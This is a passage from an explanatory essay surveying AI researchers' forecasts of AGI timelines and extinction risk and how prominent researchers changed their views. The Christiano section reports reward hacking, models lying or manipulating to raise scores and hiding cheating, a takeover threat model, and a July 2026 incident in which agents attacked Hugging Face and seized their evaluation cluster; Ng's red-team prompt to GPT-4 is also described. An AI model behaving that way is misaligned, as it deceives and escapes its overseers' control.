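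However, the study provides little evidence about what happened later. The combined dates for 2016 and 2019 were also almost the same, at 2061 and 2060, so there was no large change to explain. With only 49 people, the study could have missed a modest one.

The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is harder to explain unless researchers changed their minds. The surveys were little more than a year apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between them. AI Impacts also expanded its list from two conferences to five conferences and a journal, which changed the population surveyed, but its organisers found that the wider group gave similar answers about extinction. Many researchers probably revised their forecasts that year, but only a survey that questioned the same people before and after ChatGPT could show how many.

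### Who answers?

The response rate for AI Impacts' surveys fell from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. A low response rate leaves more room for those who reply to differ from those who don't, though it does not by itself make a survey wrong.

Critics worry that people who fear AI are more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that this drives the results. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The organisers offered payment, and about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

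Respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample. This is the most convincing evidence that committed safety researchers aren't the reason the median was so high, though people who have barely considered a question may not give very meaningful answers to it.

Two other biases probably make the HLMI date later than the profession as a whole expects. People who studied in Asia were less likely to reply and, as in 2016, expected HLMI earlier. According to Portfolio, the organisers also think they surveyed too few researchers from leading AI companies, which now publish less at academic conferences.

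Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading labs. The sample is too small to measure the size of that difference. Lab staff know more about unreleased systems, but they also have more to gain from believing in them, so the interviews don't show which group is right.

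### Would it be good, bad or merely large?

Surveys have covered AI's importance as well as its timing since 1972, when Michie asked about the risk of a machine "takeover" of human affairs. About half of the respondents considered the risk negligible, most of the rest considered it substantial, and a few considered it "overwhelming".

In a 2013 survey, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to divide 100% between five long-run outcomes of human-level machines. On average, respondents gave 24% to "extremely good" and 18% to "extremely bad" (existential catastrophe). The total of 42% is a rough measure of how important they expected the technology to be, since it counts extreme effects whether good or bad. The highly cited authors gave the extremes only 28%, mostly because they thought a catastrophe was less likely, but that is still a substantial probability.

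AI Impacts has used similar categories since 2016. The median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome from HLMI fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, before their forecasts of its arrival moved earlier. The median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

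The 2022 survey also had a question closer to the claim about reach. The median respondent saw an 80% chance that, within 30 years of HLMI, machine intelligence would dramatically speed up technological progress, for example tenfold. This is strong evidence that researchers think HLMI would matter enormously. It doesn't show that they rank it above every other project, because none of the surveys had them compare it with other projects, such as fusion or vaccines.

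### The probability of extinction

AI Impacts also asks for the probability that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kauk (2026) reanalysed 1,321 of the 2023 replies in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which compares chatbots' answers with those of researchers. The median answer was 5%, but a minority of high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

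Portfolio reports that the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3% in 2024. The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump when a small share of them change their answers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so a slight shift toward lower answers would have brought that median below 10%.

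Wording affects these answers too. In 2023, the median answer to the general question was 5%, but another group, asked about disaster caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. If both groups were estimating the same kind of risk, the second median should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Naming a mechanism probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

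Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to how the survey framed this question. One possible problem is that people who aren't used to probabilities may write 5% when they mean "almost impossible". This could explain some of the 5% answers, but not the 26% of respondents in 2024 who gave at least a 25% chance.

The question also doesn't measure what worries researchers most. In a 2024 survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, perhaps because they see those as nearly certain. But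 that ranking of worries is hard to reconcile with the idea that AGI is the most important thing happening.

Even a 10% figure can refer to a much smaller disaster. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm in the next five years at 10% without further safeguards. The report defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, so a bad enough cyberattack could count without killing anyone.

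### Do researchers think AGI matters, and should they pursue it?

In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They reported the answers of 327 people with at least two recent papers at the field's main conferences, about 5% of those eligible, in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*:

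- 73% agreed that automation through AI could plausibly change society this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution.
- 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.
- 58% agreed that understanding AGI's possible development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for their field.
- 57% thought recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI.

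The word "plausibly" makes the first two statements much easier to accept, since someone could agree while giving the event a probability of only a few percent. Still, the responses show that taking large consequences seriously was not a fringe position among language researchers before chatbots became famous. A majority thought AGI deserved attention, which suggests that interest in it extended beyond a few labs.

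Only 17% of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve essentially any important problem in language processing. On average, they guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, so believers in scale were evidently more prominent than their numbers would suggest.

Doubts about scaling persisted after ChatGPT's release. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

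The AAAI result is evidence against confidence in one route to AGI, but it isn't a forecast that AGI is far away. A researcher might expect somebody to find a new method within ten years, or might count systems that combine language models with search and other tools as new approaches, so the result is compatible with a 50% date of 2042. The respondents also hadn't yet seen the capabilities of the systems that companies built after early 2025.

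The AAAI panel also asked respondents to choose a priority, and 77% preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. But 70% opposed a halt to AGI research that would last until researchers had fully worked out how to make such systems safe and controllable. 82% thought that AGI developed by private companies should be publicly owned.

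These answers suggest that most respondents took AGI's effects seriously but didn't want to organise the whole field around creating it. Someone can think AGI would be too important to leave in private hands and still prefer to work on something else. But the respondents chose to take part in a society's consultation, so their views may differ from those of researchers at the labs where most attempts to build AGI take place.

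Researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% of respondents said a faster global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose a slower one. The share who preferred a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it than was taking place.

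### The polls of 2025 and 2026

More recent polls are smaller, but some cover the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom identified it as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees generally agreed that recursive self-improvement was possible, but disagreed about when it might happen and how governments should respond. The interviewers selected eminent researchers, so 80% is not an estimate for the whole field.

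The cybersecurity news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Under this definition, 22.3% said AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible.

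Two-thirds of these respondents therefore thought AGI either existed or was at most five years away. Cybernews described a much lower threshold than HLMI, which explains part of the contrast with 2042. A system can do a wide range of tasks well without doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Only 5.9% thought that superintelligence existed.

Of the respondents, 52.4% said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a breakthrough.

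In the same poll, 48.5% of respondents expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, and 29.1% expected it to be bad. Nearly two-thirds thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half wanted companies to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

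The Cybernews survey is weak evidence about AI researchers as a whole, though it is good evidence that some published researchers think AGI has arrived. The 22.3% who said AGI existed were 23 people, and even with a random sample, the margin of error on that figure would be about eight percentage points in either direction. The bigger problem is that Cybernews accepted people who had contributed to any paper on AI, including preprints, while AI Impacts worked from a list of authors at leading conferences. Respondents also answered within weeks of Coxon's resignation and OpenAI's decision to pause training, when the dangers were unusually prominent in the news.

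Other recent collections of researchers' opinions are even less representative. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he considered absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that people from safety teams were overrepresented.

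The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg put the chance between 60% and 80%, others thought the evidence for such a disaster was very weak, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to give an estimate. Most surveys make that third group hard to identify, because questions that require a number lead even people who think nobody knows to give a forecast.

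### What researchers have put their names to

Signed public letters are another measure of belief. Signers put their reputations behind a letter, whereas survey respondents are anonymous and can answer carelessly. But signers are self-selected, and a count of signatures doesn't show how many people saw the letter and declined to sign.

| Statement | Notable signers | What they endorsed |
|---|---|---|
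| January 2015, Future of Life Institute | Hassabis, Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and thousands of others | More research on making AI "robust and beneficial" |
| May 2023, Center for AI Safety | Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei | Making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
| October 2025, Future of Life Institute | Hinton, Bengio and Russell, along with politicians, celebrities and members of the public | Banning the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
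| July 2026, lab employees | More than 1,300 employees of leading AI labs | Finding ways to deliberately slow automated AI development |

The statement of May 2023 comes closest to endorsing the importance of advanced AI. It was a single sentence that people with different views could easily sign, because they didn't have to expect AGI soon, give extinction a particular probability or support any specific law. It also placed AI alongside other dangers rather than above them. Still, researchers and company heads were now publicly discussing human extinction, which the 2015 letter had not mentioned.

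Altman signed the statement about extinction, but he had not signed the open letter two months earlier that called for a six-month pause. Agreeing that a risk deserves priority was much easier for him than agreeing to stop work would have been. LeCun, who had accepted the cautious language of 2015, did not sign the statement.

The October 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence, which went much further than the 2023 statement. Hinton and Bengio signed both, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed only the 2023 one. Because the ban covered only superintelligence, someone could support it and still want AGI. The 2025 statement's long list of famous signers shows that concern had spread far beyond AI research, but it is not evidence of what most researchers think.

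The employees' letter of July 2026 is more informative about people who build these systems. Its signers asked for a way to slow their own employers' work, so commercial self-interest doesn't explain their support well. But they did not demand an immediate stop. An employee could sign because they expected an intelligence explosion, or because they thought it unlikely but wanted a way to slow down in case they were wrong.

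## Which researchers changed their minds after 2020, and why?

Surveys show that researchers' forecasts changed, but not why any one researcher's did. A few well-known researchers have publicly described how their views changed, and most of them gave reasons. They usually changed their minds about how soon AGI would come, and some also about whether it would be good. Hardly any had ever believed it was impossible.

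### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

On 1 May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer thought so. Two days later he wrote on Twitter, "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence." He had also become much more worried. In 2015 he feared what governments would do with AI, and by 2023 he also feared that AI systems might take control themselves.

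GPT-4 and similar models had surprised him, but he also had an argument. At Google he had been looking for ways to run neural networks on cheap, low-power hardware in which every chip is slightly different, as every brain is. Nobody can copy what one such chip has learned onto another, so the knowledge is lost when the chip breaks. In a December 2022 paper he called this "mortal computation". Comparing it with ordinary digital computing convinced him that digital systems had advantages he had underrated:

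- Thousands of identical copies of a model can study different data and then pool their changes, so that every copy knows what any of them learned.
- People have to share knowledge in sentences, which he puts at about 100 bits each. Copies of a large model can exchange billions of numbers at a time.
- GPT-4 seemed to know far more than any one person, although it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. He inferred that its learning method might be better than the brain's.

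The first two points are hard to dispute. The third is weaker, because GPT-4 was trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. Hinton was measuring knowledge per connection, but people still learn far more from each example. Ilya Sutskever, his former student, later used that comparison to argue that something important was missing.

Hinton hasn't gone back to his old view. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%, and that in late 2026 he warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

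Yoshua Bengio made the same two changes within months of using ChatGPT. He had thought machines were decades away from handling language that well. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he had thought was decades or even centuries away, might be only years or decades away. On his blog he estimated 5 to 20 years, the same range as Hinton's.

Bengio also tried to explain why he had taken so long. He already knew the arguments, and his student David Krueger had pressed them on him in 2015. In an August 2023 post about the psychology of researchers facing such risks, he wrote that it is hard to accept that your life's work might do great harm. He has since said that he thought about his children and his young grandson, and could no longer carry on as before. That explains why he switched to safety research, but it isn't evidence about when AGI will arrive.

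Bengio's view of the danger later shifted again. In January 2026 he told Fortune that he had become much more optimistic, because he thought his nonprofit, LawZero, had found a way to build capable AI with no goals of its own.

### Hofstadter's theory of minds

Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess.

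In June 2022 Hofstadter was still dismissive of language models. He wrote in The Economist that he and a colleague had tested GPT-3 with nonsense questions. Asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it answered October 2016. A year later he said on the Game Thinking podcast that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that "human beings are soon going to be eclipsed".

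Hofstadter had spent his career arguing that minds arise from loops, in which a system forms a picture of itself and acts on it. The network inside a language model passes signals in only one direction for each word it produces, and he had not expected such a design to produce anything like thought. When it seemed to, he accepted this as evidence against his theory. Someone could still defend the theory by pointing out that the model reads back each word it has written before choosing the next, which is a kind of loop.

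Hofstadter had this fear before 2023. In her 2019 book on AI, his former student Melanie Mitchell describes him telling Google's engineers in 2014 that their work terrified him, because machines might make human creativity look trivial. But until 2023 he thought this was too remote to worry about much. He changed his mind mainly about how soon it might happen, which made the fear urgent.

### Chollet and the reasoning models

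François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and in 2019 he published a test, ARC, to measure it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Memorising the internet doesn't help much, because the puzzles are new. GPT-3 scored 0%, and four years later GPT-4o scored about 5%. In June 2024 Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because its success with language models had drawn money and talent away from other ideas.

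That December, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% within the contest's spending limit and about 88% with far more computing. Unlike GPT-3 and GPT-4o, o3 worked through a problem at length before answering. Chollet called the result a breakthrough but said o3 still failed some very easy puzzles and was not AGI. In August 2025 he told Patel that he had shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to five, because AI systems could now adapt to problems they had not seen.

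It helped that Chollet had said in advance what would impress him, because a critic without a test can always decide afterwards that the latest success doesn't count. He changed his mind about timing, which didn't require giving up his 2017 argument against an intelligence explosion.

### Karpathy, from 2012 to 2026

Andrej Karpathy, later a founding member of OpenAI and head of computer vision at Tesla, was a doctoral student in October 2012 when he wrote a blog post saying that AI was "really, really far away". His example was a photograph of Barack Obama secretly pressing his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. Understanding why it is funny requires knowing how scales work, that the man can't see the foot, that people care about their weight, and that presidents don't usually behave like this. AlexNet had just won the ImageNet contest, but sorting photographs into categories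 was far from enough to understand this one.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Karpathy said it could explain the picture. He could hardly believe it, and worried that his own post might have been in the training data. Any famous example has this problem as a test, though models have since explained many new pictures.

In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was still about a decade away. He said agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions, could not remember what they learned on the job and were poor at using computers. At Tesla he had also seen how long it takes to turn an impressive demonstration into a dependable product. He described improving reliability as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. He expected AGI to blend into the existing trend in economic growth, as computers and the internet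 had, rather than cause a sudden jump.

His estimate of ten years was much shorter than the one he would have given in 2012, but much longer than those of many people in San Francisco in 2025. He said his forecasts were five to ten times more pessimistic than those he heard at AI parties there.

One of his reasons soon weakened. In the October interview he said that coding agents had been little help with his latest project. By January 2026 he wrote that within weeks he had gone from doing most of his programming by hand to having agents do about 80% of it, which he called the biggest change in how he worked in two decades. He was describing his own programming, which is easy to check, so this is weaker evidence about his other objections. But it shows how quickly an expert's judgement of what agents can do can go out of date.

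### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Unlike Hinton, he had taken the risk of an AI takeover seriously for many years. In April 2023 he put the probability of a takeover at 22%.

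His estimates of when powerful AI would arrive changed much more. In 2021 he gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and in July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored at gold-medal level. In October 2023 he told Patel that there was a 15% chance that AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a vast array of solar collectors around the sun, by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040.

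He gave three public lectures in November 2026, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He called the risk of an AI takeover within three years high. By takeover, he meant that AI systems pursue their own goals and people have no more chance of stopping them than an ordinary person has of stopping the US military. He thought the odds would be about even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

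Christiano gave shorter-term estimates in an interview with Patel. HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* dates the interview to 16 November. As thezvi (2026) quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he saw maybe a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. He thought the risk of losing control in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and much more than 10% if companies took no precautions that slowed them. But he said he had no quantitative model behind such numbers and no comparable past events to go by.

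He gave two reasons for moving his dates. First, AI systems had begun to produce research in mathematics and computer science at a rate he had not expected. According to HeadTopics, he said a single month's results would have struck him as a very productive ten years. Second, METR had just estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, despite slowdowns from scarce chips and harder problems.

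His reasons for expecting a takeover had changed less. Training rewards models for high scores, and he thinks they increasingly cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to hide it better. If a task is hard enough, the surest way to get a high score may be to take control of whatever does the scoring. He thinks this is roughly what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and ended up controlling the computer cluster that ran their evaluation. The agents had not yet come to see people as obstacles or aimed to take over completely, and he regards these as the main steps still missing.

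In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport blames OpenAI for the same incident. He says the company took an ordinary agent of the type that millions of programmers use safely, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many of them with poor containment. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping that one gets through. Negligence can explain how the agents got out, but it doesn't rule out Christiano's explanation of what they did next. A company in a hurry could be negligent again with a more capable system.

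Thezvi accepts the danger but lists several ways such an incident might end before it became a takeover. For example, an AI system might have no further use for control once it had its high score, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage. The next step in Christiano's argument is therefore less certain than the previous one.

He wants companies to pause research on making AI more capable until their security and safety work catches up. He also thinks slowing down later would be harder, because if a company built a dangerous model and then held it back, a rival might steal it.

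### Who else moved that month?

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that some former sceptics had partly changed their minds. It called the fear of a government overthrow within six months an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom thought such extreme risks were a few years away. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), published in Defense One on 19 November, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

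METR's study of Anthropic was the main reason forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates earlier. Eli Lifland, who leads the group's forecasts, had expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in about 2030, and now expected it in 2027, according to thezvi. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his date later the previous winter, to around 2030, writing that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the group's *AI 2027* scenario (The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*). He had now returned to 2027 and was "scared, sad, and angry".

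Ajeya Cotra had already found her forecasts too slow that spring. On 14 January she predicted that, by the end of 2026, the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take an expert about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on this measure at about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Even if progress had returned to its old pace of doubling about every seven months, that horizon would have passed 30 hours by December. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, since METR's 95% interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Mother Jones reports that by November she thought some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano, so their opinions aren't independent.

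Tom Davidson (2026), whose estimates of the software feedback loop came up earlier, wrote in *Updates from METR report* that he now thought AI research was much more likely to be fully automated soon, because AI was already better at it, and improving faster, than he had realised. He thought an intelligence explosion, which people were conflating with full automation, was only moderately more likely. The doubling showed that AI labour could speed up research without a chip shortage immediately stopping it, which counts against the strictest views about bottlenecks. But a shortage could still hold research back later, and some new algorithms may work only in ever-larger training runs. He still thought an explosion was "far from inevitable".

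Karthik Tadepalli went in the opposite direction. He had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then grew less comfortable with it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives two reasons:

- METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research. It found nothing about whether automated AI researchers could then master every other field, which may need data that nobody has collected. Most people who expect superintelligence late base their view on that second step.
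- Growth in the computing power available for experiments may explain part of the acceleration that METR put down to AI. METR had ruled out faster growth only in the computing power used for training.

His first point is stronger because it holds even if every number in the study is right. Someone who doubted the second step before November had little reason to stop doubting it.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that superintelligence "is arriving". He was responding to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. News' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports his reasoning that if AI could help with a problem that hard, its only remaining obstacles were specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experiments. These are large obstacles, and Frey and Amodei had named similar ones. Wang had not changed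 his mind either, since he had co-written a paper on how countries should handle superintelligence in March 2025.

### Sceptics who held their position

In 2024 Yann LeCun supported his long-standing doubts about language models with a calculation:

1. The largest models of the time trained on about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 2 × 10^13 bytes.
2. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10^7 seconds.
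3. The optic nerves carry about 2 × 10^7 bytes a second.
4. The child has therefore taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much as the model.

LeCun concluded that machines must learn mainly from watching the world. But much visual data is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to reason, so it isn't clear how much of it is necessary for intelligence. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build systems that learn to predict how the world behaves. He has also rejected the idea of AI taking over, calling it "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023.

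LeCun is less sceptical about timelines than his reputation suggests. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and pointed out that this was close to Sam Altman's forecast. He disagrees with the labs mainly about which method will work.

Gary Marcus, who had already criticised deep learning in 2018, wrote in March 2022 that it was "hitting a wall". He thinks AGI is possible but will need explicit rules and symbols as well as deep learning. After Kokotajlo pushed his dates back, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the scenario had been a "work of fiction" all along. Kokotajlo returned to 2027 a year later, so the postponement no longer counts against the scenario, though this doesn't show that the scenario is right.

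Marcus made his view testable in December 2024 by betting Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Melanie Mitchell argued in 2021 that AI researchers repeatedly mistake success at a narrow task for a first step towards general intelligence. In June 2023 she and LeCun debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto and denied that AI posed an existential threat. In October 2025 she and her colleagues reported that the best reasoning model they tested matched people's accuracy on puzzles like those in Chollet's test when it received the grids as text. However, the rules it gave for its answers relied on superficial patterns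 more often than people's did.

Mitchell and Chollet were looking at almost the same evidence. Chollet cared most that the models could now solve new puzzles, while Mitchell wanted to know whether they had found the idea behind each one. Her question matters because a system that relies on shortcuts may fail when conditions change. But if a system kept getting the right answers across most kinds of work, employers would have little reason to care how.

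Andrew Ng still thinks AGI is decades away. In late 2023, eight years after his remark about Mars, he tried to get GPT-4 to "kill us all". He gave it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, told it to cut carbon emissions, and added that people were the main cause of them. GPT-4 responded with an advertising campaign instead. This is reassuring about GPT-4 but is weak evidence about systems that can plan for longer or hide what they are doing. In January 2026 he proposed a new test for AGI, in which a judge sets several days of work on a computer and the system has to do it as well as a skilled person. He hoped a clear standard would reduce hype.

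Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, denies that a moment of take-off is coming. She argued in 2013 that the intelligence explosion began when people invented writing. In September, Bryson (2026) held to this view in *AI will not "launch" again* and said that people should spend the following six months worrying about elections, war, inequality and the climate. Like Chollet's argument about civilisation, hers doesn't establish whether machines that do their own research would make progress much faster.

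New data also gave the sceptics some support. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared popular forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicted. Naam thinks test questions with a clear right answer exaggerate what AI can do in messy work. This is compatible with METR's finding at Anthropic, which also covered only well-specified tasks. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had not released as much detail.

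### Sutskever on the limits of scaling

Ilya Sutskever did more than almost anyone to persuade the field that larger networks would keep getting better. In December 2024 he told an AI conference that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an "age of scaling" and that the field was now returning to an age of research.

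His main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people do. They score well on difficult tests but make basic mistakes at work. He described asking a model to fix a bug, which it did by introducing a second one, and then brought the first back when it fixed the second. A teenager, by contrast, can learn to drive in about ten hours. A few days after the interview, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

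He still did not think AGI was far away. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, the range Hinton and Bengio had given in 2023, but he had changed his mind about how to build it. He had also changed his mind about release. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had planned to release nothing until it had built a superintelligence, but he now thought companies should release powerful AI gradually. He said people need to see such systems because they find them hard to imagine.

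### Guzey's record of belief, year by year

Most of these accounts describe a person's views at two points in time, and people tend to smooth over what happened in between. Alexey Guzey, who founded a nonprofit for young biologists, left a fuller record, though he isn't an established AI researcher and says so himself. *How my views on AI changed every year 2017-2024* lists what he believed each year and what persuaded him, and *Why I believe in AGI (again)* continues the story into 2025.

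| Period | What he believed | What persuaded him |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–19 | AGI was decades away | Courses in machine learning seemed to have nothing to do with how minds learn. DeepMind's StarCraft program won through speed, with little strategy |
| 2020–21 | Still decades away | A video arguing that GPT-3 mostly repeated its training data |
| 2022 | AGI was a few years away | OpenAI's image generator DALL-E in August, then early access to GPT-4 in November |
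| January 2023 | He had to join OpenAI to stop AI destroying the world | Fear that safety research was failing |
| Summer 2023 | AGI was a very successful meme | ChatGPT could not follow simple instructions, such as to keep trying after a failure |
| 2024 | "AGI" might not be a coherent idea | He stopped coding, so he stopped using AI. Models also made silly mistakes |
| 2025 | Progress towards AGI was real, though the term meant little | Models could understand new texts, and reasoning models seemed creative |

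Guzey cried when he first used GPT-4, because he felt it was about to replace him. That December he predicted that he would use it for at least half an hour a day, but by mid-2024 he didn't use it at all on a typical day.

Guzey didn't weigh the evidence evenly. In 2022 he and the researcher Jacob Buckman planned to test whether a network trained to imitate chess players of three strengths could also play like a slightly stronger one. Guzey left the project after a few weeks because friends persuaded him that such research was immoral. Buckman finished it, and the network failed. Guzey dismissed the result at the time, but later thought he should have taken it seriously. He also avoided rewatching the video about GPT-3 while he believed in AGI, because he was anxious that it might prove him wrong again.

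Guzey's job also affected his belief. He spent several months at OpenAI in 2023, and the company dismissed him that October. His belief had started to fade in the summer, so the dismissal can't fully explain the change. But he later decided that losing the job had made the subject too painful to think about, and that he had spent 2024 looking for news that AI was failing. He took another job at OpenAI in January 2025, partly to get over this, and his belief returned within months.

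His responses to one puzzle show how much his attitude affected his judgement. In September 2024 he laughed at OpenAI's o1 for missing the trivial solution to a logic problem. In April 2025 its successor, o3, made the same mistake, but this time he told it to read the question more carefully, and it solved the problem. He then counted the puzzle as evidence that the model understood what it read. The second attempt did give him some new evidence, but a determined sceptic could reply that he had given the model a hint.

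His last argument is that people now pay for AI products, and the income supports more research. For decades before that, he writes, AGI researchers had only a dream to offer investors. One reader objected that OpenAI was still losing money, so investors were paying for much of the research.

### The reasons they gave

| Reason | Who gave it | What it supports best |
|---|---|---|
| A surprising demonstration | Hinton, Bengio, Hofstadter, Chollet, Christiano, Wang | AGI may come sooner than they had thought |
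| An argument about scaling or learning | Hinton on shared learning; LeCun and Sutskever on what larger models lack | Which methods can reach AGI, and what it could do |
| A measured trend | Lifland, Cotra, Davidson; Naam on the other side | How fast AI is improving on the kind of task measured |
| Personal use | Karpathy, Ng, Guzey | What current systems can do for that person |
| Concern for others | Bengio, and Guzey in early 2023 | What work to do |

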